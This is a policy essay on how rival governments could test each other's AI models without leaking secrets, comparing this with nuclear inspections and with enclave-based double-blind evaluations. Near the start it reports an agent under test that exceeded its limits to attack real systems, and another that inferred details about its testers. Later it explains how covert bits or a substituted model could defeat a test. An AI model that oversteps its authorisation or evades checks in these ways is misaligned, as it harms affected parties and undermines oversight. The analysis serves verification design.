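In guidance published on October 16, 2026, the American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance treats the actions as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent or somebody planted a backdoor in the model. To classify an incident, investigators would therefore have to establish what the testers had asked, what the model had read and whether anyone had tampered with it. The tester might have to reveal its secret questions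 to prove its innocence, and the owner might have to let a rival examine the weights.

Even complete records might not settle the matter. In some of the British runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve without exceeding its limits. Allies can accept that as an honest error, but a rival might see it as a deliberate attempt to provoke the model. AISI is also still unsure when the agent identified its targets as real.

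The allies handled the British accident openly. AISI notified GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, contacted other affected parties and worked with both developers to investigate. In its own published account, OpenAI agreed that AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks. Two rivals would need to agree on this kind of cooperation before the first test, including who would keep the records and who could stop a run.

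Keeping the model off the internet would prevent many such accidents, but it would also make the tests less realistic. AISI had allowed access so that the agents could work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. A full simulation, like the one in the September test of GPT-6 Astra, is safer, but the model may notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently. For tests between rivals, the safer choice seems right, because a less precise measurement would do less harm than a false accusation of a cyberattack.

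Isolation would not remove every risk to the testers. In April, AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. If the model ran on the owner's servers, the owner could read everything the agent had found out about the rival's testing office.

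AISI is now introducing tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to outside testers for high-risk work. Rivals could adopt similar measures and use the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September to warn each other when something goes wrong. The warning would have to come quickly, because if the testers took three days to notice an intrusion, as they did in Britain, the other government might find it first and decide for itself what had happened.

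## How nuclear inspections kept secrets from inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union shared no courts, security clearances or alliance, yet from 1988 each let the other's officers inspect its missile bases. They made this possible by limiting what the inspectors could measure and take home.

### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)*, by the nuclear analysts Panda and McKeon (2026), argues that people who apply nuclear history to AI often confuse two kinds of inspection. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's nuclear programme is civilian, as claimed, mainly by watching for the diversion of enough material to make a weapon. In the second, rival states check each other's weapons against negotiated limits. Their methods range from very intrusive inspections to a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests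 from a distance.

A test of a rival's AI model is closer to the second kind. Both states have the technology and mean to keep it, and each wants to see for itself whether the other is respecting a limit. The IAEA, by contrast, is an international body, and most of the states it inspects have promised never to own nuclear weapons. But many of the sites it visits are commercial, which is mostly not true of weapons inspections, and their owners have trade secrets to protect from competitors as well as from armies. An American AI company would worry about a Chinese tester passing its secrets to either group.

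### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, fear of spying determined what a nuclear treaty would cover. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

The two sides haggled for years over the number of visits. A chronology in Time records that Moscow proposed three a year in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20, then withdrew the offer in November 1961 and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and the State Department's *Summary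 of Print Volume VII* notes that no interpreter was at the meetings. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but Moscow still would not go above three.

President Kennedy tried to separate inspection from espionage. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), he offered to accept any reasonable precaution on the inspectors' journey, as long as they could confirm they were in the right place and search a small area freely. He admitted that a tremor might occur near a secret military base, but thought the two sides could agree on arrangements for that too.

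On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

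Khrushchev may have most wanted to hide Soviet weakness. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, who had spent hours with him in July 1962. Thompson found him obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but thought he probably cared more about hiding his relative weakness. This was one diplomat's reading, but British officials between the wars had also worried about revealing their own weakness.

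An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers of inspections, three and seven, as political judgements rather than technical findings. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 14% chance of visiting at least one test with three inspections and a 31% chance with seven. They would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but a state determined to cheat might risk a secret test under either limit.

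The negotiators ended the dispute by excluding underground tests from the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors to visit, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty, signed in August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It reduced radioactive fallout, but both sides could still develop weapons underground.

An AI agreement could likewise limit only released products. Unreleased models like Mythos would then be unrestricted, as underground nuclear tests were.

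### Counting neutrons from outside the canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that carried one. The two missiles had an identical first stage, and the Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20.

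The solution, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, was to count fast neutrons. The material in a nuclear warhead gives these off constantly, and they pass through the canister wall. In the summer of 1989, an American team took readings at one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, and Soviet escorts confirmed them. Those became the benchmark for later visits. Inspectors accepted a missile as permitted if its canister's reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. On each visit, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were.

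The equipment stayed outside the canister and took no picture of the warhead, so the inspectors did not learn its shape or how its parts fitted together. They didn't need to, because the treaty limited missiles, not warheads, and they measured neutrons only to tell one missile from another. If the warheads were similar, three would give off about three times as many neutrons as one, so even a crude measurement could distinguish the missiles, and its lack of detail protected Soviet design secrets.

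Opening a canister at random guarded against attempts to fool the detector. If one canister in nine held a banned missile with its radiation disguised, each visit would have an 11% chance of exposing it, and six visits would have about a 50% chance. In the treaty's first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, and both made all 20 each year.

Inspectors also watched a factory without going inside. The plant at Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and still made the SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on checking AI hardware, says Americans spent two decades outside the plant, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Americans did not examine anything smaller. Checking what leaves through a gate is much less useful for a model's weights, which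 can leave on a portable drive or through a cable.

The hosts also needed to know that the inspectors' instruments only counted neutrons. Under START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, the inspecting side had to provide a sample of nearly every item of its radiation equipment for the other side to examine or buy, according to the State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. An AI developer would likewise want to examine a rival's test software before letting it run beside an unreleased model.

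### Covered warheads and the end of New START

START and its successor, New START, also limited warheads. New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The United States and Russia exchanged detailed figures twice a year, covering the missiles, launchers and bombers at each base, and notified each other of changes in between. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year to check this information.

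At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts then opened the front section of that missile but kept each warhead under a separate cover. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the total with the declaration, without seeing what the warheads looked like.

If the hosts said that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check by measuring its neutrons. They used the detector only on objects the hosts had declared non-nuclear, so it revealed nothing about the hosts' warheads unless the hosts had lied about an object, in which case the warhead's radiation would expose the lie. Sandia Lab News, published by the American weapons laboratory that designed the detector, notes that the equipment came from the INF Treaty, under which it took the same measurement for a different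 purpose.

UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), a field trial by the UN's disarmament research institute, applied this idea to an agreement under which states would remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain bases. Inspectors had to confirm that the items they found were not nuclear, using procedures modelled partly on New START.

New START's inspections ended for reasons that had little to do with what inspectors might see. Both sides stopped them in 2020 because of COVID-19. As Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*, Russia formally halted them in August 2022, and the State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing to resume. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked Russian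 inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but this became harder to confirm. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Each country could still photograph the other's missile silos from space. The United States and China would have no such fallback if a dispute over Taiwan ended an AI testing agreement.

### Managed access at chemical plants

Chemical weapons are harder to inspect because the evidence may be inside an ordinary factory full of trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state request a challenge inspection of any site in another. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of giving notice, and the accused state can't refuse.

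A state inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention can limit what inspectors see, under rules known as managed access. The hosts may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of visiting all of them. They may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the convention. If they close off part of the site, they must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is happening there. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, also lets states protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon.

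An AI test could copy the restriction on chemical analysis by having software grade the answers on the owner's computers and report only a pass or fail. But a listed chemical has a definite structure that an instrument can identify. It is harder to judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, and human graders would sometimes need to see the text.

It is uncertain how well managed access would work against a hostile government, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. For biological weapons, promises to protect secrets were not enough. Wasil and colleagues write that the United States rejected a proposed system of checks over concerns about proprietary information. According to War on the Rocks, the talks also failed over biodefence and export controls.

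### A box that shows only pass or fail

Covers are enough when inspectors only have to count warheads. If an agreement required a state to dismantle them, inspectors would want to confirm that each object being dismantled was a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal its design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only whether it meets them, for example with a green or red light.

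Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) calls their project the first in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them worked together on how to verify that warheads have been dismantled. Mykkeltveit (2012) explains that the barrier was essential because showing Norwegians how a warhead works would have broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

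Britain and Norway also practised managed access with an imaginary warhead. In December 2008, the two teams negotiated what the inspectors would be allowed to do, and in June 2009 the inspectors followed the dismantlement at a site in Norway. The Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors, so each side experienced the other's usual position. Britain hosted an exercise in 2010. American and Chinese officials could rehearse an AI test in a similar way, taking turns as owner and tester of a model that contains no secrets.

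Britain and Norway jointly designed the device's hardware and software, and kept the design simple so that both countries could understand all of it. This mattered because the host had to be sure that the device would not leak secret data, and the inspectors had to be sure that its green light was genuine. It is difficult for inspectors to be sure of this because a device that has measured a warhead may have secrets in its memory, so the host will want to keep it and could tamper with it before the next visit.

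One way around this is to build several identical boxes. With ten, the inspectors could pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart at home. If the host had doctored only one box, the inspectors would have a one in ten chance of using it for the measurement, and if it had doctored more, they would find evidence in the boxes they took apart.

Developing the barrier was slow. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the partners were still working on it after eight years, although they were friendly and no real treaty depended on it. An earlier effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002 and ended without producing a working inspection system.

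A host who knows the thresholds for passing an inspection also knows exactly which changes will go unnoticed, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. If the box checks for at least 500 grams of plutonium and a warhead contains four kilograms, the host could remove three and a half kilograms and still get a green light.

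### Proving that two warheads match

The three researchers proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They based it on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these proofs in the 1980s for digital use.

The conference paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they match without telling him the number.

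1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, and chooses a new, large random number for each pair.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If both buckets match in every pair, he can be fairly confident that they match in the tenth.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals are equal, he accepts that the bags matched.

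Suppose each bag held 30 marbles and each bucket in the last pair already held 7,412. Bob counts 7,442 twice, but he can't tell whether that is 7,412 plus 30 or 7,347 plus 95. If Alice's bags held 30 and 25, she could cheat by putting five extra marbles in one bucket of one pair, but this would work only if Bob left that pair uncounted, which has a one in ten chance. If they repeat the whole procedure three times, her chance of succeeding every time is one in a thousand.

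A little information can still leak. If Bob happened to count only 12 marbles, he would know that the bag held no more than 12. The researchers' design for warheads avoids this by using counters that start again from zero after reaching 7. If a counter starts at a random 5 and the measurement adds 4, it ends at 1:

(5 + 4) mod 8 = 1

The starting number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, so the final number is too, whatever the measurement was. The inspector therefore learns nothing from one reading. But if two counters started at the same secret number, the inspector can compare their final readings to see whether the two measurements differed.

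*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a way to compare two warheads by firing neutrons through them. A plain image of the neutrons that got through would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the negative of the expected image. The host loads 700 counts where 300 neutrons should arrive behind a genuine warhead, and 550 where 450 should arrive. A genuine warhead therefore produces a flat image, with about 1,000 counts everywhere. If someone has removed plutonium, more neutrons get through and the image is no longer flat.

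The host might cheat by loading one set of detectors with a negative that matches a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one being tested. A cheating host has to guess the inspector's choice in advance and will be right half the time. Its chance of escaping detection through five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%, in line with the 95% confidence that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give.

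Unlike with an ordinary image, the host can protect its secrets here by being honest. Glaser told Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, that a false warhead would eventually show up in the picture and teach the inspector something about the design. An honest mistake, such as placing a genuine warhead slightly out of line, could do the same.

The method shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors still need a reference warhead they know is genuine. They might choose one at random from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on the missiles it relies on.

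*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported the first demonstration with real objects. The detectors had no electronics that a host could rig. They held droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck them. A matching object gave the expected flat result, but the experiment used no weapons material and at most 1,200 bubbles per detector. A count of 1,200 varies randomly by about 35, or 3%, which could hide small changes. The researchers wanted to repeat the test with more bubbles and nuclear materials.

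The later paper *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a different disguise, in which the beam passes through both the object and a filter whose composition the host keeps secret. Inspectors can at most work out the combined mass and isotopes of the two, much as Bob sees only the sum of the marbles. The study relied on a large research facility. The method suited the plutonium parts of a dismantled weapon, not a whole warhead, and was not yet a full zero-knowledge proof. No treaty has used either method.

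### The rehearsal of 1988

Governments can test their instruments together before they agree on how to use them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to bury a cable close to the bomb and calculate the size of the blast from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred seismographs, which could be far away.

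In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The two governments then finished the rules for checking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit on the size of explosions, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Much of this progress was due to better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev, but the experiment also let both sides argue about results from the same explosions.

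Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the experiment as an example of intense rivals collaborating on verification methods. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a joint test of two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, on tasks involving a harmless organism. Neither side would need to give the other access to a closed model. The two sides would learn whether their experts gave the same answer the same score, and how often repeating a test changed the result.

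Panda and McKeon recommend doing this sort of technical work before there is political demand for it, and propose an exchange between verification experts. Shih and colleagues also see a place for research on verification tools that both countries could trust. Goldston expected the demand to come suddenly, with politicians asking scientists what they had ready.

### What carries over to AI models

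Some of the nuclear methods should transfer fairly well. Rivals can examine each other's equipment, choose at random what to check, and word a limit so that testers need only a narrow answer. They can also copy New START's combination of declarations and spot checks, which would reduce the number of transcripts a tester sees. Suppose an owner runs 1,000 agreed tests, declares the results and falsifies 50 of them. A rival that repeated 30 tests chosen at random would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one false result. If the owner had falsified only one, the chance would be 3%, so spot checks would catch widespread lying much more reliably than a single important lie.

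The most serious difference is that a person who copies a model's weights has the model, while a spy with a full set of warhead drawings would still need plutonium, factories and several years to build a warhead. The Soviet Union also already had thousands of warheads.

A warhead is also hard to replace unnoticed. A missile that inspectors see on Monday will almost certainly be in the same silo on Friday, and satellites may spot the crane if someone moves it. But an AI developer can retrain a model, or swap in a different one within minutes. Testers might spend a week on a harmless version while the dangerous one ran elsewhere. They could check that two files of weights are identical by comparing short digital fingerprints, which is much easier than comparing two warheads, but they would still have to establish which file the developer was using.

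Nuclear inspectors could tolerate some error because a single violation mattered little. One hidden warhead would have exceeded New START's limit by less than 0.1% and hardly changed the balance between the two countries. Inspectors of AI models have less room for error, because one hidden model that could help to build a biological weapon would break the whole agreement, and its owner could run thousands of copies.

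Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* criticises the analogy, arguing that arms control relied on physical signals that outsiders could measure, whereas a model's weights and code give no external sign of how it will act. This is true of weights that nobody runs, but testers can measure a model's behaviour by running it. Inspectors could use neutron counts to identify a missile without learning how its warhead worked. When a model fails a weapons test, however, the answer that proves the breach also gives the testers dangerous information.

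War on the Rocks also makes a strategic objection. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality and their ability to destroy each other. If one country expects AI to give it a lasting advantage, it may see no reason to accept limits. The article still finds the methods of arms control useful and draws on its history throughout.

Supporters of the analogy reply that verification made agreements possible between governments that deeply distrusted each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the 1988 experiment and Project Vela, an American programme that improved the detection of nuclear tests from a distance. An article in Lawfare argues that cryptography could let AI inspectors see less than nuclear inspectors did, because a computation can prove a result without exposing the data behind it. That may be right, but the warhead protocol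 shows that turning a sound idea into a device governments would use can take a long time.

The two camps are often talking about different things. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses especially on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and the essay on Votkinsk is about racks of computers. The nuclear analogy works reasonably well for chips and data centres, because inspectors can count chips, and data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. The critics have the better case on testing what a model will do, where the methods that transfer are mostly ways of organising an inspection, not of measuring the thing inspected.

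Panda is a critic of the AI-nuclear analogy, but he and McKeon think one lesson holds. They write that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political. The Soviet record supports them. In 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow three visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, even with precautions during the inspectors' journey. Under the treaty Gorbachev signed in 1987, American officers made 20 short-notice inspections a year of missile sites, which were far more sensitive. Their neutron counters relied on physics that was already old in Khrushchev's time.

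## Testing a model without handing it over

An information barrier like the one Britain and Norway developed for warheads could also work for AI. It would run the owner's model on the tester's questions, hide the model from the tester and the questions from the owner, and release only an agreed result. In 2026 engineers tested a small commercial model using a similar system. Cryptographers can also prove statements about a model without revealing its weights, but so far the process is slow. Neither method can show on its own that the owner really uses the model it submitted.

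### A test inside a protected chip

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a chip meant to keep data and code secret even from the machine's owner. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign statements, called attestations, about the software it is running. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down.

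A signed statement lists the software by its hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters even one character of a program. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way to build a test on this. Between two states, it would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the code. The owner writes the program that runs the model, the tester writes the one that asks the questions and grades the answers, and each reads the other's. They can exchange a mock model and mock questions to work with. Each side relies on its own programmers to notice code that would smuggle secrets out.
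2. One side starts the enclave and becomes the host. The host can switch the machine off but should have no other advantage. The other side has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware.
3. The chip signs its list of fingerprints, and each side compares them with those of the programs it approved. Each side also sends a random number for the chip to include, so that the host can't reuse an old statement. Both have to trust the chip's maker, which could vouch for a false chip or build in a secret way to read the memory.
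4. The owner sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The tester has to trust the owner to send the right model.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down. The owner has to trust that the result contains nothing else.

A fingerprint is useful only if both sides know what software it belongs to. They can find out by building the software from published source code with a process that always produces exactly the same file. But an owner's code for running its model may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its program if a software tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. The hidden parts could add two lists of numbers, for example, but not send data over a network.

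### Whose chip, and whose building

According to Trask and colleagues, the host and the chip's maker would have to collude to break these protections. A company that rents computers can reasonably assume they won't. A Chinese tester at an American site could not, because the developers are American and so are NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, which make the chips in these designs. With the maker's help, an American host could produce a valid attestation for a test that never took place. A Chinese laboratory that loaded its weights into an American chip would have to worry that the maker would help copy them. The Americans would have the same worries about a Chinese chip.

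Even an honest maker can't fully protect a machine in the hands of a hostile state. Researchers with physical access have broken the protection of several kinds of enclave, and a state that hosts the test has that access for as long as it likes. MIRI, a research institute that studies how states could verify limits on AI, warns in its *Summary* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. It says current protections aren't designed to stop such an attacker from extracting a chip's private key. A host with that key could sign any statement.

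The risk depends on who hosts the test. A tester that hosts could break into the enclave and take the weights, while an owner that hosts could break in, read the questions and forge a pass. The owner has good reason to insist on hosting, because the tester can write new questions but the owner can't take its weights back. The tester then couldn't be sure that a pass was genuine. The two sides could reduce this doubt by picking the machine at random from a sealed stock, guarding it together during the test and destroying it afterwards. A host from a third country might also help, if both sides trusted it.

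Another approach avoids relying on any chip that both sides must trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply computers it trusts, rerun the same work on both sets and compare the results. Physical monitoring would help to stop the computers from leaking what they process. The tester could rely on its own machine's answer if the two results matched, but the owner would have to load its weights onto a machine that its rival had built. The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes.

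### What engineers have built

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this kind of joint computing, ran a first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute, AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, an old open-weight model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call and nothing was secret. The tester could see the model's whole architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together.

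*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) described a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves, a conservative choice of hardware. It noted that enclaves on AI chips would allow larger models but could not yet combine several chips. Testers can also use the prototype's software fingerprints to reject a version once someone finds a flaw in it. This protects later tests, but it can't recover weights that have already leaked.

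On March 27, 2026, the American government's CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) mentions national security as one reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity. It describes planned research and reports no results yet.

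On August 27, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the first test with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an outside research institute that works on auditing AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot.

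Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. AVERI agreed to let some of Google's code stay secret and unchecked because rewriting it would have taken too much work. Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the system software to check its fingerprint. Google was testing its own model on its own cloud, and its own service verified the attestation. AVERI had little reason to suspect fraud, but a rival state could hardly accept these weaknesses.

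The pilot also did not solve the problem of distillation. AVERI decrypted the model's answers for its staff to grade, so the enclave protected Google's weights and AVERI's questions but not the transcripts. A rival state in AVERI's position could have used the transcripts to train its own model.

A frontier model would be much harder to test this way. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take at least 13 chips, and running the model would take more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that until chipmakers can protect whole clusters, enclaves are suited to limited checks on a single chip. The paper on the OpenMined trial warns that clusters may also leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

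Enclaves could eventually make deeper tests safer. Recordings of a model's internal activity can reveal its weights, but a program inside an enclave could analyse them and release only its conclusion. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors record and alter a model's internal activity while controlling what data they could export.

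### How much can leave with the result

A test that releases only a pass or fail for each of 1,000 questions reveals at most 1,000 bits. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each holds 8 trillion bits, so even a thief who used every released bit to copy the weights would need 8 billion such tests to steal them all. The 100,000 transcripts from the earlier example would release 8 billion bits in one test.

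An honest result usually carries much less than the maximum. If the tester already expects the model to pass about 99% of the questions, the 1,000 answers tell it only about 81 bits:

1,000 × (−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99) ≈ 81

A total score would carry less than 10 bits, and a single verdict at most one.

But 1,000 bits can also hold 125 characters of text, enough for a password or a short description of a training method. A dishonest tester could write a grading program that ignored the model's answers and used the passes and fails to encode a message from inside the enclave. The program would need only ordinary arithmetic, so a list of approved operations would not stop it. The owner should read the whole grading program or allow only a single verdict to leave the enclave.

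The timing of results can carry information too. If the tester can distinguish 1,000 different delays before each answer, each delay carries up to 10 bits, ten times as much as the answer itself. Releasing all the results together at a fixed time would prevent this.

The number of bits that get out doesn't show how much the information matters. One bit is enough to answer whether a model can break into a well-defended network by itself, and a rival's military would probably value that bit more than a gigabyte of ordinary transcripts. An enclave can't hide the answer from the tester, because the test is run to find it out.

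### Measuring what leaks

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a monitoring system for rivals needs "filterability". The system has to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore whatever else they see isn't enough. Daley also wants designers to test what leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. For example, a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a state that stores the reports may learn more from them later with better AI.

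Daley cites recent work on six limited verification tasks as evidence that designers can measure and reduce leakage. He gives no figures from it, and says it doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state, a possibility he calls conjecture.

A developer can measure leakage by checking how much better analysts guess a secret after seeing the test results. Suppose the developer used one of 16 possible training methods. Analysts guessing at random would pick the right one 6.25% of the time. If the results let them pick it 50% of the time, their chances are eight times better, a leak of 3 bits (log₂ 8). Running this exercise before a real test could reveal a serious leak. But if the analysts learn nothing, more skilled ones might still find a leak.

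*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) similarly distinguishes between finding one prompt that makes a language model leak a secret and certifying that leakage stays below some limit for every prompt in an agreed set. An owner trying to rule out leaks therefore has the same difficulty as a tester trying to rule out forbidden answers.

Even truthful reports can together leak a lot of information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds this for transcripts of AI systems questioning each other, and includes in the leak what people can learn when a session breaks off. In an enclave test, a host that switched off the machine just before the hardest questions would reveal something about its model. The two sides would need a rule for unfinished tests, such as repeating them with new questions and treating a second interruption as a refusal. According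 to the paper, shorter exchanges and less precise reports might help, but each would need its own analysis.

The two sides could also limit the number of tests. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) does this for AI on small devices, because a model's outputs can reveal the model even if nobody can open the device.

### Is it the model in use?

None of these protections help if the owner submits a harmless model and keeps using a dangerous one. Revealing less makes this deception easier, because testers might notice that the model was weaker than the owner's products if they talked to it for a week, but not if they were told only that it had passed.

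To solve this, the owner could first combine the weights with a secret random number and publish a fingerprint of the two together. This fingerprint is called a commitment because it fixes the owner's choice of weights without revealing them. The enclave can then confirm that its loaded weights match the commitment. MIRI recommends checking that the code and weights in the test are the same as those used in training or deployment, which could expose an attempt to submit a weaker model.

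Confirming that the tested model is the one in everyday use is harder, because the owner would also have to prove what its ordinary machines run. This is starting to happen commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and lets the public check which versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions are approved. But developers update their models often, and even a harmless change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so a treaty would have to specify which changes require a new test.

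The tester could also check a sample of the owner's past work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which the owner commits to records of its computing as it goes, and the tester later picks some at random for a confidential check. Like spot checks of declared test results, this would probably miss a few important cases. If a weapons programme used an undeclared model for ten important questions, and those were among a million recorded answers, rerunning 300 answers with the tested weights would have only a 0.3% chance of exposing the swap.

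Records also don't help with machines that the owner hasn't declared, since attestation shows only what the attested chip is running. Inspectors might look for unexplained electricity use, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this is weak evidence. On NVIDIA's A100 chips, power measurements alone could not in the worst case rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared machine's capacity. With extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work, inspectors could reduce this to 5.9% in the most restricted case. If the same percentage held for a site with 10,000 chips, the owner could still hide 590 chips' worth of work, more than enough to run a large model.

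*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. An auditor could later demand the original data and have a confidential facility check it. This would make it hard to use a hidden model inside a monitored cluster, because its answers would have to leave through a monitored cable. The method would not cover a secret cluster elsewhere.

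A leak-proof test can show that a particular set of weights passed, but much of the evidence that the owner has no other model would have to come from intelligence agencies, data centre inspections and whistleblowers.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

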